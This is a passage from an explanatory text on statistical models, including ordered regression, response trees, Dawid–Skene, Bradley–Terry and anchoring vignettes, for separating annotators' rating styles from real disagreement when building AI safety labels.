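**Ordered regression** estimates the thresholds in the earlier model of how a response style changes a safety label. It models the probability of a rating of *k* or higher, whereas the Rasch model compares *k* only with the adjacent rating. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends ordered regression for rating data and notes that common software, including R and Python packages, can fit it. Adding random effects accounts for repeated ratings by the same person.

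Tutz points out that ordered regression and the Rasch model behave differently when rating categories are merged, as they are when a developer turns graded ratings into safe/unsafe labels. The usual logistic form of ordered regression still holds after 3 and 4 are merged into "unsafe", and the annotator's threshold for a 3 becomes the threshold for "unsafe". The Rasch model generally no longer holds after such merging, so its thresholds have no equally simple meaning for the new labels.

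If each annotator has separate thresholds, the ratings alone cannot fix the zero point of latent harm, because adding 1 to the latent harm of every response and to every threshold would leave all the predictions unchanged. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) used one set of thresholds for everyone for a similar reason. A developer can instead keep separate thresholds and set the average latent harm to zero, as long as the annotators' items overlap enough to put them all on the same scale. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a looser approach from crowdsourcing, in which each worker has "soft" boundaries that reflect a bias toward particular answers.

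**Response trees** model one rating as several decisions. On a five-point agreement scale, the annotator first decides whether to choose the midpoint. If they don't choose it, they decide whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to do so strongly. Each decision has its own probability, and the probability of a rating is the product of the probabilities of the decisions that lead to it.

Suppose two annotators rate their agreement with the statement "this response is harmful" from 0 to 4. Annotator A chooses the midpoint 20% of the time and annotator B 50%. When they take a side, each agrees with the statement 70% of the time, but A chooses the endpoint in half of those cases and B in a fifth.

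| Annotator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 28% | 56% |
| B | 3% | 12% | 50% | 28% | 7% | 35% |

With a cutoff of 3, A would usually label the response unsafe and B usually would not. A tree model would show that they choose "harmful" equally often when they give a non-neutral rating.

Simple trees go too far in treating the last decision as style. A truly dangerous response should make anyone more likely to choose "strongly agree", and Tutz objects that such trees ignore this information. Newer versions let the tendency behind the agree/disagree decision also influence later decisions. Tutz also describes a simpler model that uses a single number per person to shift ratings toward the middle on both sides of the scale.

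Trees help with the ambiguity of the midpoint. Tutz cites research on whether people choose it to express a moderate view or because they are unsure. Separating the midpoint from the other answers keeps unsure answers from counting as moderate harm. But on a scale from "not harmful" to "completely harmful", a 2 means moderate harm, and a tree that treats it as a refusal to take sides would discard that information.

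**Dawid–Skene** (1979), which Raj describes as the classic model of rater effects, assumes that each item has one true category and gives each annotator a table of error rates. For example, a cautious annotator might label 95% of truly unsafe responses and 30% of truly safe ones "unsafe", while a lenient annotator might do so for 60% and 5%. If half the responses are truly unsafe, an "unsafe" label is correct 76% of the time from the cautious annotator and 92% of the time from the lenient one.

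Developers usually don't know the true categories, so the method starts from the majority labels and estimates each annotator's error rates from them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method can go wrong if one country supplies most of the workforce. The starting labels will reflect that country's habits, and annotators from elsewhere will appear inaccurate when they disagree.

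The error tables can describe nearly any habit, including a tendency to turn every 3 into a 2. But a table for a five-point scale has 25 entries, one for each combination of true and chosen rating, and 20 of them must be estimated because each of the five rows adds up to 100%. The model also ignores the order of the categories, so it has to learn separately that mistaking a 3 for a 4 is more common than mistaking a 0 for a 4.

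**Bradley–Terry models** can include annotator terms too. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, used one to turn psychiatric experts' ratings into preferences. Eight experts rated possible answers to 57 questions on triage and documentation from 0 to 100. The researchers converted these ratings into pairwise comparisons, dropping ties, and fitted this formula:

*P*(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[γ + α(β_i − β_j)]))

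β is the quality of an answer. The slope α shows how decisively an annotator separates good answers from bad ones, and γ is an offset. A constant that an annotator adds to all ratings cancels out in a comparison, so γ means something else here. It is a lean toward whichever answer the formula lists first.

A safety team could always list the refusal first, so that γ represents an annotator's general liking for refusals. If the helpful answer is better by 1, an annotator with α = 1 and γ = 0 prefers the refusal 27% of the time. With γ = 1, the figure rises to 50%. An annotator with α = 2 and γ = 0 prefers the refusal only 12% of the time. The model can show that one annotator likes refusals more than another does, but it can't distinguish a liking that all annotators share from higher quality in the refusals.

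Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most differences between the experts were legitimate, so they kept the correction small by restricting the range of γ and α. With these terms, the answer that the question's author considered best always ranked among the top three of five, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model sometimes ranked it lower. The author's choice is an imperfect standard because the researchers designed the questions to be ambiguous. They used the resulting preferences to evaluate models rather than to train them.

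### Connecting annotators through shared items

None of these models can distinguish a group of annotators that rates severely from one that rated more harmful material unless shared items link the groups.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest having about three to five annotators rate each output. Some items must also go to annotators from different pools. Kennedy and colleagues gave each worker 26 comments, six from a common reference set and the rest from overlapping batches. Seventy of the reference comments received more than 200 ratings each.

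Overlap need not be very expensive. If four pools split 10,000 items and each item normally gets one rating, having all four pools rate 500 of the items would add 1,500 ratings, an increase of 15%. If the gap between two pools' ratings varied across items with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 100 shared items would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.16 points.

Estimating individual thresholds takes more data than estimating average gaps. An annotator who has given only two 4s provides little evidence about the threshold between 3 and 4, even if they have given many 1s and 2s. The shared items should therefore cover the whole range of harm.

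If too few annotators know both languages, pools that work in different languages can rate translations of the same items. But a translation can make a threat sound stronger or weaker, and the model's estimates of how annotators differ would then include this effect.

### Wording statements both ways

The reversed wording described earlier separates acquiescence from severity, which shared items do not. A developer can add an acquiescence term, *a*, to the model and have annotators rate some responses against both "this response is harmful" and "this response is harmless".

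The annotator's effect on the log odds of choosing the next higher agreement rating is then *a* − ρ for the first statement and *a* + ρ for the second.

If these effects are 0.7 and −0.1, *a* is 0.3 and ρ is −0.4, so the annotator is somewhat acquiescent and somewhat severe about harm. Without the reversed statement, the model would have counted all of the 0.7 as severity.

The developer only needs to reverse a few dozen items to estimate *a*, which the model can then use to correct the annotator's other agreement ratings. It helps to place the two statements in each pair far apart, because someone who sees them together may make the second answer match the first. The correction also depends on the statements being true opposites. An annotator could reasonably hesitate to call medical advice either "harmful" or "harmless" if it is useful to most people and risky for a few.

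### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are fixed examples that everyone rates along with the real material. In health surveys, as Minusa and colleagues explain, people rate their own condition and that of hypothetical people described in short passages. Their ratings of these passages show how they use the scale.

For safety annotation, a developer might write three answers about household cleaners. The mild one lists products that people should not mix, the moderate one says which mixture gives off the most dangerous gas, and the severe one encourages the user to expose a neighbor to the gas. Two annotators rate, from 0 to 4, these three vignettes and a new answer.

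| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild vignette | 0 | 2 |
| Moderate vignette | 2 | 4 |
| Severe vignette | 4 | 4 |
| New answer | 3 | 3 |
| Position of the new answer | Between moderate and severe | Between mild and moderate |

Both annotators gave the new answer a 3, but they disagree about it, because A considers it worse than the moderate vignette and B considers it milder. Vignettes can also show that an apparent disagreement is only a difference in rating style. If A gave another answer a 1 and B gave it a 3, both would have placed it between the mild and moderate vignettes.

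Positions like these require no statistical model, but they can be ambiguous. B rated both the moderate and severe vignettes 4, so a new answer that B rates 4 could be anywhere from moderate upward. A model that estimates thresholds from the vignettes can combine B's ratings with those of other annotators, but it cannot recover a distinction missing from B's ratings.

Minusa and colleagues name two assumptions behind the method. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real material. An annotator who recognizes the vignettes as a test might violate this assumption by rating them with unusual care. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the same level of harm in each vignette. The comment about the Catholic Church described earlier would violate this assumption.

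*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a study of AI judges, shows why developers should test their anchors. It defined the ends of a quality scale using answers already known to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer to compare against, judges gave right answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, more than double the gap. Harm ratings have no equivalent set of correct answers, so a developer would have to rely on pilot ratings and interviews from every country involved.

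### The objection to a single scale

The Rasch model gives each response one value of θ, so it assumes for every item that everyone is judging the same amount of harm. The vignette method assumes this only for a few chosen examples. Mishra and colleagues reject this assumption for safety ratings and call the separate perceptions in their own model crucial in pluralistic settings, where people's values differ.

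Suppose annotators in one country rate a religious insult 3 and a violent threat 1, while an equal number in another country do the reverse. Both items average 2, so the model gives them the same moderate severity θ, which matches neither country's view. If the second country supplied most of the ratings, θ would follow its judgments, and the first country's ratings would look like errors.

Rasch practitioners can make this worse because they expect the data to fit the model and treat a poor fit as a sign of a problem with the questions, the raters or the concept. Kennedy and colleagues used measures of fit, along with other indicators, to remove workers who seemed to give poor labels. Such checks can flag people who click at random, but also people who rank harms carefully in an unusual order.

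One approach is to estimate a separate scale for each cluster of annotators. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not racist. Each person labeled between 379 and 1,575 comments racist. Their model, which did not fix the number of scales in advance, sorted the annotators into clusters of six and four. It gave every comment a separate severity score for each cluster, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60.

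Each annotator also had an individual threshold, which separated strictness from perspective. Annotators 1 and 7, for example, belonged to the same cluster and responded equally strongly to its severity scale. Annotator 7 had an even chance of labeling a comment racist when its severity was about average, while annotator 1 had an even chance only when the severity was 1.4 standard deviations above average. A majority vote would have mixed this difference in strictness with the disagreement between clusters, which centered on politically charged comments.

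The ten annotators had similar social and demographic backgrounds, so the clusters did not correspond to cultures. A developer who built one scale per country might miss the real divisions. But ten people are too few to show that the same two clusters would appear in a larger workforce, and a developer who used separate scales would still have to decide which cluster's judgment the model should learn.

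Another reply is to correct the thresholds while letting groups disagree about particular responses. This means adding a term *d*, which represents how much more harm a group sees in a response than other groups do:

log(*P*_k / *P*_(k−1)) = θ + *d* − δ − ρ − τ_k

In the example of the insult and the threat, *d* would be positive for the insult and negative for the threat in the first country, and the corrected labels could keep both judgments. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted similar terms to test whether AI raters treated comments about some groups differently. They interpreted the results as possible bias, but such terms could also describe a legitimate difference in judgment.

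The extra term has the usual identification problem when a group sees more harm in everything, because a higher *d* for every response has the same effect as a lower ρ for every annotator in the group. A cautious developer could leave the group's average ρ uncorrected and correct only each annotator's difference from it. If a country's annotators had an average ρ of −0.5 and one of them had −0.9, the correction would remove only the extra −0.4. This preserves a shared judgment about harm, but also a shared habit of giving high ratings.

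Correcting the spacing of the thresholds is less likely to distort the group's overall level of concern, but it could flatten real differences between mild and serious harm. Annotators who perceive those differences more sharply can look as if they have an extreme response style. Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem by not correcting the ratings. Their measures can help a developer choose raters, but they do not produce adjusted labels to train on.

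### Use in training

No published study appears to have corrected annotators' labels with one of these models, trained a language model on the corrected labels and measured its refusals. Kennedy and colleagues came closest. They trained models to predict their corrected hate speech scores from a comment's text and, in their main approach, the annotator's estimated ρ. The best version predicted the answers to the ten questions, then converted them into a score that correlated at 0.843 with the corrected score. A version that predicted the score directly reached 0.839. Both versions relied on the correction, so comparing them does not show how much it helped. The models also scored comments rather than answering requests.

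*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies related statistics to training language models. It estimates how informative each checklist verdict is about an answer's quality and uses these estimates to calculate the reward. The method corrects for differences between criteria, so it would not correct for a human annotator's response style.
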